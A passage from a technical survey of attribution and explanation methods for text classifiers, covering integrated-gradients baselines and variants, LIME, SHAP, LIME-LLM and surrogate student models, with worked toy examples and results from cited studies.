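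Aghababaei and colleagues got the opposite result in 2025. They compared four baselines on tweets, film reviews and personal stories, using a RoBERTa-based model that scores how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. The mask token was consistently the worst, though the differences were small. Zeros, padding and the average embedding performed about equally well. They chose zeros because the model's output on that baseline was closest to 0 for most text lengths. The studies used different models and tasks, so a baseline that works for a sentiment classifier needs to be checked again for another model.

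The choice of baseline also matters inside a network. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) applied integrated gradients to the separate parts of each BERT layer and checked whether the results for the parts agreed with the result for the whole layer. The baseline for the attention part affected this agreement most.

### Points that match no word

Like SmoothGrad's noisy copies, the points along the straight line from the baseline to the input almost never match a real token's embedding. If a token's embedding is (1, 2, 1) and the baseline is zero, the halfway point is (0.5, 1, 0.5). Most of the gradients in the average therefore come from inputs unlike anything in the training data. Sanyal and Ren argue that these gradients can make the scores worse.

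Their repair, Discretized Integrated Gradients, takes a route that stays closer to real words. It builds the route backwards, from the word to the baseline:

1. Find the words whose embeddings are nearest to the current word's. In the main DistilBERT experiment there were 500 of them.
2. Choose one of these neighbours as an anchor. One version picks the neighbour that needs the smallest correction in step 3, and another picks the one with the most numbers already between the word's and the baseline's.
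3. Keep each of the anchor's numbers that lies between the word's number and the baseline's. Replace every other number with the word's own number, moved 1/m of the way to the baseline. The corrected anchor is the next point on the route.
4. Repeat the search from the anchor until there are m points. Then multiply the gradient at each point by the distance to the next one, and add up the results.

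Suppose the word is (1, 2), the baseline is (0, 0), the anchor is (0.6, 2.5) and m is 10. The anchor's first coordinate, 0.6, lies between 0 and 1, so it stays. Its second, 2.5, lies outside the range from 0 to 2, so 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.8 replaces it, giving the point (0.6, 1.8). Because of this correction, the points are usually near real words but do not coincide with them. For DistilBERT on SST2, the average distance to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.227.

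Sanyal and Ren compared the methods on the same nine combinations of model and film-review data that Enguehard later used. They removed or masked the top-scoring 20% of words and, separately, kept only those words. By their count, the new method outperformed the other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations. For DistilBERT on SST2, comprehensiveness rose from 0.248 to 0.310. The gains were small or absent with RoBERTa, and ordinary integrated gradients scored higher for that model on IMDb, at 0.226 against 0.198. People who saw highlighted sentences and the predicted labels also ranked the new explanations higher, but their rankings are evidence only of plausibility.

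It is less clear that closeness to real words explains the improvement. Sanyal and Ren also tried anchors drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. On IMDb, these gave about 90% of the gain in one of the masking tests, so the search for neighbours contributed little there. Across the nine combinations, the correlation between closeness to words and test scores ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, and each correlation was based on only three methods.

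The discretized route also makes the completeness error harder to control. Adding points makes the sum more precise on a straight line, but it changes a discretized route. The error rose from 2.3% with 10 points to 11% with 300. Inserting midpoints between existing points reduces the error, though the midpoints are again not words. Sinha Roy and Kundu measured much larger errors, with medians between 30% and 110% depending on the model and data.

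Their own version, Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients, first marks evenly spaced points on the straight line and then looks for a word near each. It cut the median errors to between 15% and 31% and raised comprehensiveness for DistilBERT on SST2 to 0.389, against 0.248 for ordinary integrated gradients. The new version used the mask token as its baseline, whereas the 0.248 is identical to Sanyal and Ren's result with padding as the baseline. Enguehard got 0.445 for the same model and dataset with a straight line and the mask token, so the change of baseline could account for the whole improvement.

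### Varying one word at a time

Enguehard objected to the straight line for a different reason. Integrated gradients changes every word at once, so halfway along, every embedding is partway between its baseline and the original word, and the text may mean something quite different. For each word, Sequential Integrated Gradients replaces only that word with the mask token, integrates from this altered text to the original, and adds up the scores across the word's embedding. It then divides all the words' scores by a common factor.

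Enguehard's comprehensiveness results on SST2 were:

| Model | Baseline | Integrated gradients | Discretized | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | padding | 0.251 | 0.310 | 0.466 |
| DistilBERT | mask token | 0.445 | 0.384 | 0.473 |
| RoBERTa | padding | 0.227 | 0.249 | 0.398 |
| RoBERTa | mask token | 0.405 | 0.263 | 0.440 |
| BERT | padding | 0.235 | 0.292 | 0.393 |
| BERT | mask token | 0.345 | 0.287 | 0.392 |

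With padding, the discretized method beat ordinary integrated gradients, as Sanyal and Ren had reported, but with the mask token it did worse. This reversal occurred in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Enguehard concluded that staying close to real words may matter less than Sanyal and Ren thought.

The sequential method had the highest comprehensiveness in every row, and its scores barely depended on the baseline. Its lead over ordinary integrated gradients was large with the padding baseline but modest with the mask token baseline. On the other two datasets, it did worse in two of the six comparisons that used the mask token.

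Some of Enguehard's measures are unsuitable for comparing baselines. Gradient times input uses no baseline, so its results should not depend on one. Its comprehensiveness for BERT on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews was 0.143 in both sets of runs. But its log-odds score, which measures the change in the logarithm of the predicted probability after masking, went from −0.806 to −0.438. The likely reason is that the test's replacement token changed along with the baseline.

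The sequential method has a simple interpretation. Completeness holds for each word separately, so before the final division, a word's score equals

F(text) − F(text with only that word masked)

With exact integration, masking words one at a time would therefore give the same ranking. Masking needs one extra run of the classifier per word and no gradients. Enguehard did not include this simpler procedure in the comparison. The tests may also favour the sequential method, because they too remove or mask words and record the change in the prediction.

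The sequential method therefore brings back the saturation problem. In the two-word classifier with both words present, each word scores 0, so their total no longer matches the change in output from a text with neither word.

The sequential method takes longer on longer texts, because every word needs its own integral. On SST2, where sentences averaged about 25 words, Enguehard compared it at 10 points per word with ordinary integrated gradients at 250 points, which takes about the same time. The sequential method still did better for BERT, at 0.373 against 0.352. But it took around five days to run on 2,000 IMDb reviews with BERT on one graphics processor.

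Aghababaei and colleagues found much less benefit in 2025. The sequential method took about ten times as long as ordinary integrated gradients on short tweets, 4.66 seconds compared with 0.45. It improved comprehensiveness only for texts of up to about 10 tokens, and otherwise showed no gain. They ran it with 50 points instead of 300 on three of the four datasets to save time, but found that the number of points had little effect in this range.

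### Sampling baselines along the path

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) keeps the straight line but uses many baselines instead of one. Each baseline is a random position s on the line. The method computes integrated gradients from each baseline to the text and averages the results.

They prove that the sampling is unnecessary. A gradient at position α enters the calculation only if the starting point s came before it. Averaging over starting points therefore multiplies each gradient by G(α), the probability that s is less than α:

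PSIG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ G(α) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

If every starting point is equally likely, G(α) = α, so gradients near the original baseline get almost no weight and those near the text get nearly full weight. A single weighted sum gives the attribution with the same amount of computation as ordinary integrated gradients. For smooth functions, its error shrinks faster than that of random sampling as the number of points grows.

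The new scores add up to a different total, the output on the text minus the average output over the starting points. This works against the method on saturated classifiers. In the two-word classifier with both words present, each word scores

∫₀^½ α dα = ⅛

and the total is ¼. The average output along the route is ¾, so the arithmetic is consistent. But the output changes only in the first half of the route, the part that the weighting plays down, and each word's score falls from ½ to ⅛.

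Kamalov and colleagues present lower noise as the main advantage. They model the gradient as a signal plus independent random noise at every position, and prove that uniform sampling reduces the variance of a score to a third. Part of this reduction comes from the scores being smaller. For a linear function, the weighting halves every score but reduces the standard deviation of the noise only to 58% of its old value, so the noise becomes larger relative to the score.

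Kamalov and colleagues confirmed the reduction to a third in experiments on a linear, a quadratic and an S-shaped function, each with three variables and artificial noise. They did not test the method on text or on a trained neural network.

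## LIME: a linear model fitted around one text

Gradient methods need access to the inside of the classifier. Other methods change the text and record how the output changes. Occlusion, the simplest of them, deletes one word at a time:

score(word) = f(text) − f(text without that word)

The score measures the effect of actually deleting a word instead of estimating it from a slope, but it misses words that can substitute for each other. When both words are present in the two-word classifier's input, each scores 0, as it did with the plain gradient.

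Deleting both words together would reveal their effect, but occlusion does not do this. Testing every combination of deletions is impractical for most texts, since even a 25-word sentence has more than 33 million. LIME tests a random sample of combinations and summarises the results with a linear model.

### The procedure

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which is short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that it uses only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on closed models. "Local" means that the linear model, the surrogate, has to imitate the classifier only on variations of one text. For the review "we never feel anything for these characters", the procedure is:

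1. List the distinct words. Here there are seven, so a row of seven 1s and 0s can describe any variation of the review.
2. Draw the number of words to delete. Every number from 1 to 7 is equally likely. Suppose it is 3.
3. Pick three words at random and delete them wherever they occur. Without "we", "anything" and "these", the text is "never feel for characters", and its row is (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1).
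4. Run the classifier on the shortened text and record the probability of the class to be explained.
5. Give the sample a weight that depends on how close it is to the full text.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 thousands of times, then fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the rows.
7. Report the words with the largest coefficients, positive or negative.

The weight in step 5 uses the cosine distance between the sample's row and a row of all 1s. This distance depends only on the share of distinct words that remain:

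D = 1 − √(share kept), weight = exp(−D² / 2ν²)

The kernel width, ν, sets how fast the weight falls as more words are removed. The official Python package for LIME has a default width of 25 for text, which corresponds to ν = 0.25 because the package multiplies distances by 100 (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). At that width, a version of the seven-word review has a weight of 0.96 with one word missing, 0.62 with three missing and 0.05 with six missing.

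The fit in step 6 is a ridge regression. It chooses an intercept b₀ and a coefficient b_i for each word to minimise

Σ weight × (f − b₀ − Σ b_i z_i)² + λ Σ b_i²

where z_i is 1 if word i is present and 0 if not. The first part measures how badly the surrogate predicts the classifier. The second is a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards 0. By default the package uses 5,000 samples and reports ten words. The default penalty, λ = 1, has little effect with that many samples and a few dozen distinct words, according to Mardaoui and Garreau.

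By default, the LIME package deletes every occurrence of a word at once, which suits classifiers that ignore word order. Another mode scores each position separately and replaces each removed word with a placeholder. The documentation recommends this mode only for classifiers that use word order. These include LSTMs and BERT, so the default is the wrong choice for most current classifiers.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find a shortcut in a classifier they had trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Relying on these words did not lower the held-out accuracy, because the held-out posts had the same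 headers.

### LIME on the two-word classifier

Suppose a text consists only of "dull" and "boring". To keep the arithmetic simple, fit the surrogate to the shortened texts alone, with no penalty. There are three of them:

| Sample | f | What it forces |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | intercept = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | coefficient of "dull" = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | coefficient of "boring" = 1 |

The surrogate fits all three exactly, so the weights don't affect the fit. For the full text, it predicts 1 + 1 = 2, but the classifier outputs 1.

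R², a common check on a surrogate, would not reveal this error. It is the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) uses it to measure local fidelity. On the three samples R² is 1, yet the surrogate is wrong about the text it is meant to explain. The package also returns the surrogate's prediction for the original text, and comparing it with the classifier's output would reveal the error.

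The package itself would give lower scores here because it always includes the original text as one of the 5,000 samples. About half of the samples are empty texts, each with a weight of only 0.0003, so their combined weight is slightly less than that of the original. With the default penalty also applied, each word scores about 0.22.

Longer texts avoid this peculiarity, because many of the samples keep both words and the surrogate has to compromise between them and the rest. Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas give these scores for each of the two words:

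| Text | Kernel width | Score of each word |
|---|---|---|
| the two words only | any | 1 |
| the two words and one other | very wide | 0.67 |
| the two words in a long text | very wide | about 0.5 |
| the two words in a long text | default | about 0.37 |

The classifier treats "dull" and "boring" the same way in every row, so the differences come entirely from LIME's sampling and weighting. A narrower kernel lowers the scores because it gives more weight to samples with few deletions. "Dull" affects the output only if "boring" has been deleted, and most of those samples still contain it. As the kernel narrows further, the scores approach 0, the score that occlusion gives.

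### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. When it is applied to a text, the words are added one at a time, starting from none, and a word's score is the change in the output when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. In the two-word classifier, the first word added raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second changes nothing. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so each scores ½.

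With M words, the same average is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of words that excludes word i, and |S| is the number of words in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. For "dull", the empty set contributes ½ × 1 and the set containing "boring" contributes ½ × 0.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on this value. They proved that, among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values have three properties:

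- Local accuracy: the intercept and the scores add up to the model's output on the full input.
- Missingness: a feature absent from the input scores 0.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever else is present, its score does not fall.

LIME breaks the first of these when it predicts 2 for the two-word text.

Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's own regression produces Shapley values if it uses no penalty and a different weighting. For a sample that keeps k of the M words, the weight has to be

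(M − 1) / [ (M choose k) × k × (M − k) ]

where "M choose k" is the number of ways to choose k words out of M. When k is 0 or M, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. The surrogate must therefore match the classifier exactly on the empty text and on the full text. In the two-word classifier this sets the intercept to 0 and makes the scores add up to 1. The samples (1, 0) and (0, 1) have equal weights and both pull towards 1, so the best compromise is ½ and ½.

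Away from these extremes, the two weightings also treat short fragments differently. For the seven-word review, LIME gives a sample with one word missing about 21 times the weight of a sample with one word left, while the Shapley weighting gives them the same weight. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016) compared the weightings on decision trees. The choice of weighting noticeably changed the size of the scores for a tree that used 3 of 100 features, and it reversed the direction of some effects for a tree that used all of its 10 features. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) points out that other weightings in the same regression also lead to recognisable values, so fitting a linear model does not by itself determine what the scores mean.

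The proof that Shapley values are unique also depends on an agreed definition of f when some words are absent. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two main definitions. One replaces the absent features with reference values, whatever the remaining features are. The other averages the model's output over realistic inputs that contain the remaining features. For example, suppose "Kong" is removed from a review of a Hong Kong thriller. If a random word takes its place after "Hong", the classifier's output may change a lot. If the replacement comes from realistic texts, it will nearly always be "Kong" again and the output will hardly change. The two definitions give the same Shapley values in general only when the features are independent, which the words of a sentence are not. Lundberg and Lee use the second definition for SHAP, but their practical approximations assume independence.

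### What LIME's coefficients measure

Mardaoui and Garreau worked out what LIME's coefficients converge to as the number of samples grows. With a very wide kernel and a long text, the result is simple. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, write it as

coefficient ≈ 3 × (average output when the word is kept − the same average taken over all words)

In the two-word classifier, the output is always 1 when "dull" is kept. When an unrelated word is kept, the output averages 5/6, because about one in six of those samples has lost both "dull" and "boring". The difference is 1/6, so the coefficient for "dull" is about 3 × 1/6 = ½, as in the table above.

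Like integrated gradients, LIME satisfies the linearity axiom, apart from sampling noise. Mardaoui and Garreau used this to check LIME on rules with known answers. For a model that only detects whether one word is present, that word gets a coefficient of 1 and every other word gets 0. They also tested a rule that outputs 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". For a long text and a very wide kernel, their formulas give about 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the other two words. The Shapley values are close, at 0.67 and 0.17, and add up to exactly 1. On a review with 35 distinct words and the default settings, LIME gave these three words high scores and all the others scores near 0.

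Their other test case was a linear model that reads TF-IDF values. A word's TF-IDF is high if the word is frequent in the text and rare in the collection as a whole. LIME's coefficient for a word then comes to about

1.36 × the word's weight in the model × its TF-IDF in the text

The factor differs from 1 because the package's version of TF-IDF scales each text's vector of values to length 1, so deleting some words raises the values of those that remain. The derivation assumes a very wide kernel and many words that each make up a small part of the text, but the formula also matched LIME's output at the default kernel width.

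These results are reassuring for simple models, but the same analysis found that a word's score can change sign with the kernel width. In one example, "came" counted against the prediction at ν ≈ 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. A narrow kernel mostly measures a word's effect in nearly complete text, while a wide one also measures its effect in fragments, where a nonlinear classifier can respond differently. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

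Random sampling is another source of variation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists it among the sources of uncertainty in LIME that users should not overlook. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the coefficients settle down with enough samples, but the number that guarantees this grows as

d⁹ × exp(10/ν²)

where d is the number of distinct words. At the default width, the exponential alone is about 3 × 10⁶⁹, and with 30 distinct words d⁹ adds a factor of 2 × 10¹³. The package uses 5,000 samples. This doesn't mean that LIME is hopelessly unstable. The bound is a number of samples that is certain to be enough, and far fewer may do, as the close match in their experiments suggests. But the theorem offers no assurance for an ordinary run.

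A user can check the stability of an explanation by running LIME several times with different random samples. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos score stability as the average cosine similarity between the coefficients from such runs. This score would not show whether the explanation depends on the kernel width, because all the runs use the same width.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also list more than a dozen variants of LIME. DLIME replaces random samples with clusters of existing data, OptiLIME searches for a good kernel width, and BayLIME adds prior knowledge, which can introduce bias if it is wrong. Their own variant replaces the linear surrogate with a neural decision tree, which is a decision tree converted to a neural network so that it can be trained further. A tree could represent "dull or boring" exactly, which no linear model can do, but it would give a rule instead of one number per word. They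 tested the method only on tabular data.

### Replacing deleted words with fluent text

LIME's samples are often not sentences that anyone would write. For example, "The movie was bad" may become "movie bad". If a classifier was trained only on ordinary writing, its outputs on such fragments may be a poor guide to how it handles the original text. Tests of faithfulness that delete words have the same problem.

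LIME's random deletion of words is particularly awkward for CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or unacceptable. When LIME is used to explain why a classifier finds a sentence unacceptable, most of the texts it generates are unacceptable too.

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to fill the gaps instead of leaving them. The method chooses which words to keep, and the language model replaces the others but must leave the kept words unchanged. Each choice of kept words produces one new text, and the sample contains 20 of these. For half of them, the language model must choose words that preserve the classifier's predicted label. For the other half, it must push the text towards a different label without using synonyms of important words, so that "terrible" becomes "great" and not "poor". A linear surrogate then predicts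 the classifier's outputs based on which words were kept.

This method keeps some words fixed, whereas the earlier LLiMe lets a language model paraphrase the text freely. A paraphrase can change the vocabulary, grammar and tone at once, which makes it hard to attribute a change in the output to any one word.

The main experiment used BERT classifiers and 50 correctly labelled texts from each of three datasets: SST-2 (film reviews), CoLA and HateXplain (hateful and offensive posts). It measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a word marked by people gets a higher score than an unmarked one. Random scores would give 0.5.

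| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM scored highest on all three datasets, but the scores compare its explanations with human marks, so they measure plausibility. The design may also favour agreement with people. When the language model is used to change the label, the method gives priority to replacing words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. Mihaila and colleagues also tuned the language model's instructions on examples with marked evidence. Some of the agreement could therefore come from what the language model has learned about which words matter, regardless of which words the BERT classifier used.

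LIME's scores look suspicious. Its 0.255 on CoLA is much worse than chance, and reversing its ranking would raise the score to 0.745, above every method in the table. Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's failures to broken text, but broken text would more likely produce scores near 0.5. LIME may instead have explained the wrong class. The researchers ran the official package with default parameters, and by default it explains class 1. In CoLA's usual numbering, class 1 is "acceptable", but all 50 test sentences were unacceptable. If nobody changed this setting, every LIME score for CoLA had the wrong sign. The same mistake would affect half of the SST-2 sentences, which would explain why the average there is near chance. This is a conjecture, but the large gains over LIME, from 34% on SST-2 to 135% on CoLA, need confirmation before anyone relies on them.

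The comparison with integrated gradients is closer and depends on the language model that fills the gaps. The results above used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, LIME-LLM scored 0.578 on SST-2 and 0.550 on HateXplain, below integrated gradients on both. On a second measure, which gives more weight to whether the top-scoring words are marked ones, integrated gradients scored 0.483 against LIME-LLM's 0.425 on SST-2 and did marginally better on HateXplain.

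LIME-LLM also weights the samples differently, averaging two similarities to the original text. One is based on shared words and the other on sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a whole sentence as a list of numbers. Shared words alone did better than this average on CoLA (0.622), and embeddings alone did better on SST-2 (0.697), although Mihaila and colleagues describe the average as consistently better.

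Twenty samples are very few for a linear fit. A sentence with 25 distinct words has 26 unknowns, counting the intercept, so the samples alone cannot determine the coefficients, which also depend on the regression's penalty. More samples would take more tokens and time. With Claude, each explanation took one call and an average of 1,806 generated tokens, and all 150 explanations took 58 minutes, or about 23 seconds each. LLiMe needed 3,550 calls and 11 hours. Mihaila and colleagues have not tested the method on long documents.

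Filling gaps also changes what the score means. When "great" replaces "terrible", the classifier's output reflects both removing one word and adding the other. LIME-LLM's coefficient for "terrible" therefore depends on what the language model tends to write in its place.

### When LIME and gradient scores agree

LIME deletes whole words, while gradients measure the effect of tiny changes to embeddings, but in some cases the two methods provably give the same or nearly the same results. The simplest case is a linear model on TF-IDF values. Gradient times input scores each word as its weight times its TF-IDF value, and Mardaoui and Garreau's formula for LIME gives 1.36 times that product, so the two methods rank the words almost identically.

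Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, proved a related result for the version of LIME that handles tables of numbers. If the model is linear, LIME's average coefficient for each feature is proportional to the model's gradient for that feature. The constant of proportionality differs between features and depends on LIME's settings. Some settings make it 0, so a feature that matters to the model can be missing from the explanation.

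For nonlinear models there is the equivalence that Agarwal and colleagues proved between SmoothGrad and a noise-based version of LIME. That version uses no distance weights and no penalty, so with a single input the slope of the fitted line is

covariance of input and output / variance of the input

Stein's lemma shows that, for normally distributed noise, SmoothGrad's average gradient equals the same ratio. With finite samples the two still differ, and in the experiments SmoothGrad converged with fewer noisy copies. More noise also makes both methods more stable. The proof gives an upper limit on how fast the scores can change between nearby inputs, and this limit is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise.

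The equivalence fails when LIME deletes whole words. In a long text containing both "dull" and "boring", LIME gives each word about 0.37 at the default width, while SmoothGrad with modest noise gives practically 0.

Lopardo and colleagues compared the methods on a small network with one layer of attention. The network gives each token t an attention weight α_t and computes a list of numbers v_t from its embedding. The last layer turns v_t into a single number, written here as w·v_t, and the output is the sum of α_t × (w·v_t) over all the tokens. Real networks of this kind average several such sums, but one is enough to show the pattern:

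| Method | Score of token t |
|---|---|
| Attention weight | α_t |
| Gradient times input | α_t (w·v_t) + a term for the change in attention |
| LIME | about 1.5 × [α_t (w·v_t) − α_u (w·v_u)] |

Gradient times input and LIME share the leading term, α_t (w·v_t), which is the token's direct contribution to the output. If a token has an attention weight of 0.4 and w·v_t is −2, it lowers the output by 0.8. From the attention weight alone, a reader would think the token is important but could not tell that it counts against the class. If w·v_t is 0, the token adds nothing directly, however much attention it gets. This gives a mathematical reason for the earlier warnings against reading attention weights as explanations. In a sentiment example, attention ranked "popular" first. All the methods gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient times input showed that it counted against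 a positive prediction.

The two methods differ after the leading term. The extra term in gradient times input measures how the attention weights would shift if the token's embedding changed slightly. LIME's second term comes from the unknown token, marked u in the table, which replaces deleted words in this analysis. If the unknown token has an attention weight of 0.1 and w·v_u is −1, the token above scores 1.5 × (−0.8 + 0.1) = −1.05. If the unknown token would instead contribute −0.8 in the same position, the score is about 0, even though the original token still lowers the output by the same amount. LIME's score therefore depends on the replacement, as the score from integrated gradients depends on the baseline.

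The LIME formula is an approximation for a wide kernel and long texts with no repeated words, though it closely matched the package's output on a 99-token review with some repetition. It covers only one layer of attention, whereas BERT's smallest standard version has 12, with further nonlinear steps between them. Lopardo and colleagues warn that errors in the approximation could build up from layer to layer.

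## Student models that imitate the classifier or its explainer

LIME fits a new surrogate for every text. Each surrogate takes thousands of runs of the classifier, and none describes the classifier as a whole. A single student trained on many texts can summarise the classifier's behaviour if the student is readable and copies the classifier's outputs. A student that copies an explainer's scores instead can produce explanations quickly, but it is usually another neural network that people can't read.

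### Copying the classifier

To build a readable student, a researcher runs the classifier on a large set of texts and trains a simple model, such as a linear model, a decision tree or a list of if-then rules, to predict its outputs. The student should reproduce even the classifier's mistakes, such as calling a negative review positive. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) notes that training on the classifier's labels instead of the true ones can make the student's predictions match the classifier's much more closely.

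Fidelity is how closely the student's outputs match the classifier's. It is preferably measured on texts that the student did not see in training. The simplest measure is the share of texts to which both models give the same label. When the student predicts a number, researchers often use R², the share of variation in the classifier's output that the student reproduces, as they do for LIME's surrogates.

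The two measures can give different impressions of the same student. Fitting a linear model by least squares to the four texts of the two-word classifier gives

student's score = 0.25 + 0.5 x1 + 0.5 x2

| Text contains | Classifier | Student's score | Student's label at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither word | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| "dull" only | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| "boring" only | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
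| both words | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |

All four labels match, so fidelity is 100% by the first measure. But each score is off by 0.25, so the squared errors add up to 0.25. The squared differences between the classifier's outputs and their average of 0.75 add up to 0.75. R² is therefore 1 − 0.25/0.75, or two thirds.

The student also computes its labels differently from the classifier. It adds 0.5 for "boring" whether or not "dull" is there, but once a review has one of these words, adding the other doesn't change the classifier's score. Someone reading the student's formula would wrongly conclude that the classifier scores a review with both words as more negative than a review with one.

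Even with a perfect R², the student could reach its predictions differently from the classifier. Suppose every review in the sample contains both "dull" and "boring" or neither. A student that uses only "dull" would match the classifier exactly, even though the classifier treats the two words alike. The difference would appear only in a review that contains "boring" alone. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls agreement between predictions external fidelity, and notes that it does not guarantee that the surrogate decides in the same way as the original model.

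A student with high fidelity can also miss what makes a network better than a simple model. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs from tabular data, then fitted a linear student to the network's predictions. The student's R² against those predictions was 0.92. Against the true costs, the network's R² was 0.87 and the student's was 0.67, worse than the 0.78 of a linear model trained directly on the costs. The network's advantage must lie largely in the part of its behaviour that the student failed to copy.

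### How well readable students match text classifiers

In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted small rules to classifiers built from Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open language model with 800 million weights. Each rule was a linear model with 16 yes-or-no variables, which recorded whether particular words appeared in the text in one version and events inside the classifier in the other. The table gives the percentage of unseen texts on which each rule agreed with the classifier, alongside the percentage reached by always giving the classifier's more common label.

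| Task | More common label | 16 words | 16 internal variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 50.0 | 92.3 | 98.3 |
| Sentiment | 56.2 | 62.3 | 84.3 |
| Formality | 51.5 | 78.7 | 95.3 |
| IMDB reviews | 52.2 | 69.8 | 89.5 |
| Toxicity | 57.2 | 61.0 | 90.5 |
| Sarcasm | 54.8 | 66.3 | 75.0 |
| Average | 53.7 | 71.7 | 88.8 |

A short list of words is easy to read, but it works well only for spam. For toxicity, it does little better than always predicting the same label.

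The internal variables come from converting the classifier's numbers at each token into scores for the words in its vocabulary. The variable "worse" is on if "worse" is among the top-scoring words at any token, even if the text doesn't contain it. On average, when a variable was on, the text contained the named word only 9.8% of the time. In "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variable "amazing" came on at "soooo", but "bad" and "worse" outweighed it. These rules therefore need access to the classifier's internals, and readers can't take the variables' names literally.

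The averages also overstate how well the rules capture what is specific to each classifier. The classifiers were 85.5% to 98% accurate, so any model that learns the task well will usually agree with them. When Gao and colleagues refitted the internal-variable rules to the true labels, average fidelity was 88.7%, almost the same as before. Texts that the classifiers got wrong are a harder test. On 281 such texts, the original internal-variable rules made the same mistake 66.2% of the time and the word rules 50.9%.

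In a further experiment, Gao and colleagues kept the rules fixed but trained a small network to predict the 16 internal variables from the text, so that the rules could run without the classifier. Fidelity rose to 91.1%. Training the small network on the classifier's output probabilities as well raised fidelity to 93.3%, but lowered the network's accuracy on the internal variables from 0.686 to 0.655 on a scale of 0 to 1. It predicted all 16 correctly for only 17.1% of texts. With the extra training, the student matched the classifier's labels more often but gave a less accurate account of how the classifier reached them.

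A student's measured fidelity can depend heavily on the measure used. In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) trained a student to imitate a neural network that chooses from 8,922 diagnosis and procedure codes for hospital discharge summaries. The student was a set of linear models, one per code, that used only which words a summary contained and never saw the true codes. Its AUC, averaged over codes, was 0.980, meaning that it nearly always scored summaries to which the network had assigned a code higher than those without it. A linear baseline trained on the true codes reached 0.734. But the student's average F1, which measures agreement on the yes-or-no decisions, was only 0.052. Wood-Doughty and colleagues think this is probably because the student's scores were not proper probabilities, which made the cut-off of 0.5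 unsuitable.

They also answer an objection from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that if we can't be certain an explanation is faithful, we can't know whether to trust it or the model. They reply that fidelity can be measured, and that before explaining a high-stakes prediction, a user can check whether the student and the network agree on that case. This check is useful, but as the two-word example shows, the two can give the same label for different reasons.

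Extracted rules can also be unstable. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018), in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, extracted if-then rules from a network that sorted newsgroup posts into four science topics. The best rules matched the network's labels with an average F1 of 0.80. One rule assigned a post to electronics if "used" counted in favour and eight other words, including "key" and "medication", were absent. Changing the random seed and one setting of the rule-learning algorithm made the scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 to 18 percentage points, depending on the topic.

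More flexible students match the model they imitate more closely but are harder to read. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, used 61 measurements of school essays, such as sentence length and punctuation problems, to imitate six essay-scoring networks. Random forests, which average many decision trees, reached an R² of 0.81 to 0.95 on unseen essays. A random forest is too large to read, so Hemenway and Wolfe then applied SHAP to it, which adds a second explanation on top of the first. The names of the measurements can also mislead, as the one labelled average word frequency was calculated from word length.

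### Copying the explainer

A student that copies an explainer takes a text and predicts the scores that the explainer would give each token. Situ, Zukerman and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Explain*, called their version L2E and trained it separately on six teachers:

- occlusion
- gradient times input
- LIME
- Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by Lundberg and Lee's weighted regression
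- Deep SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by passing differences from reference texts back through the network
- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the tokens

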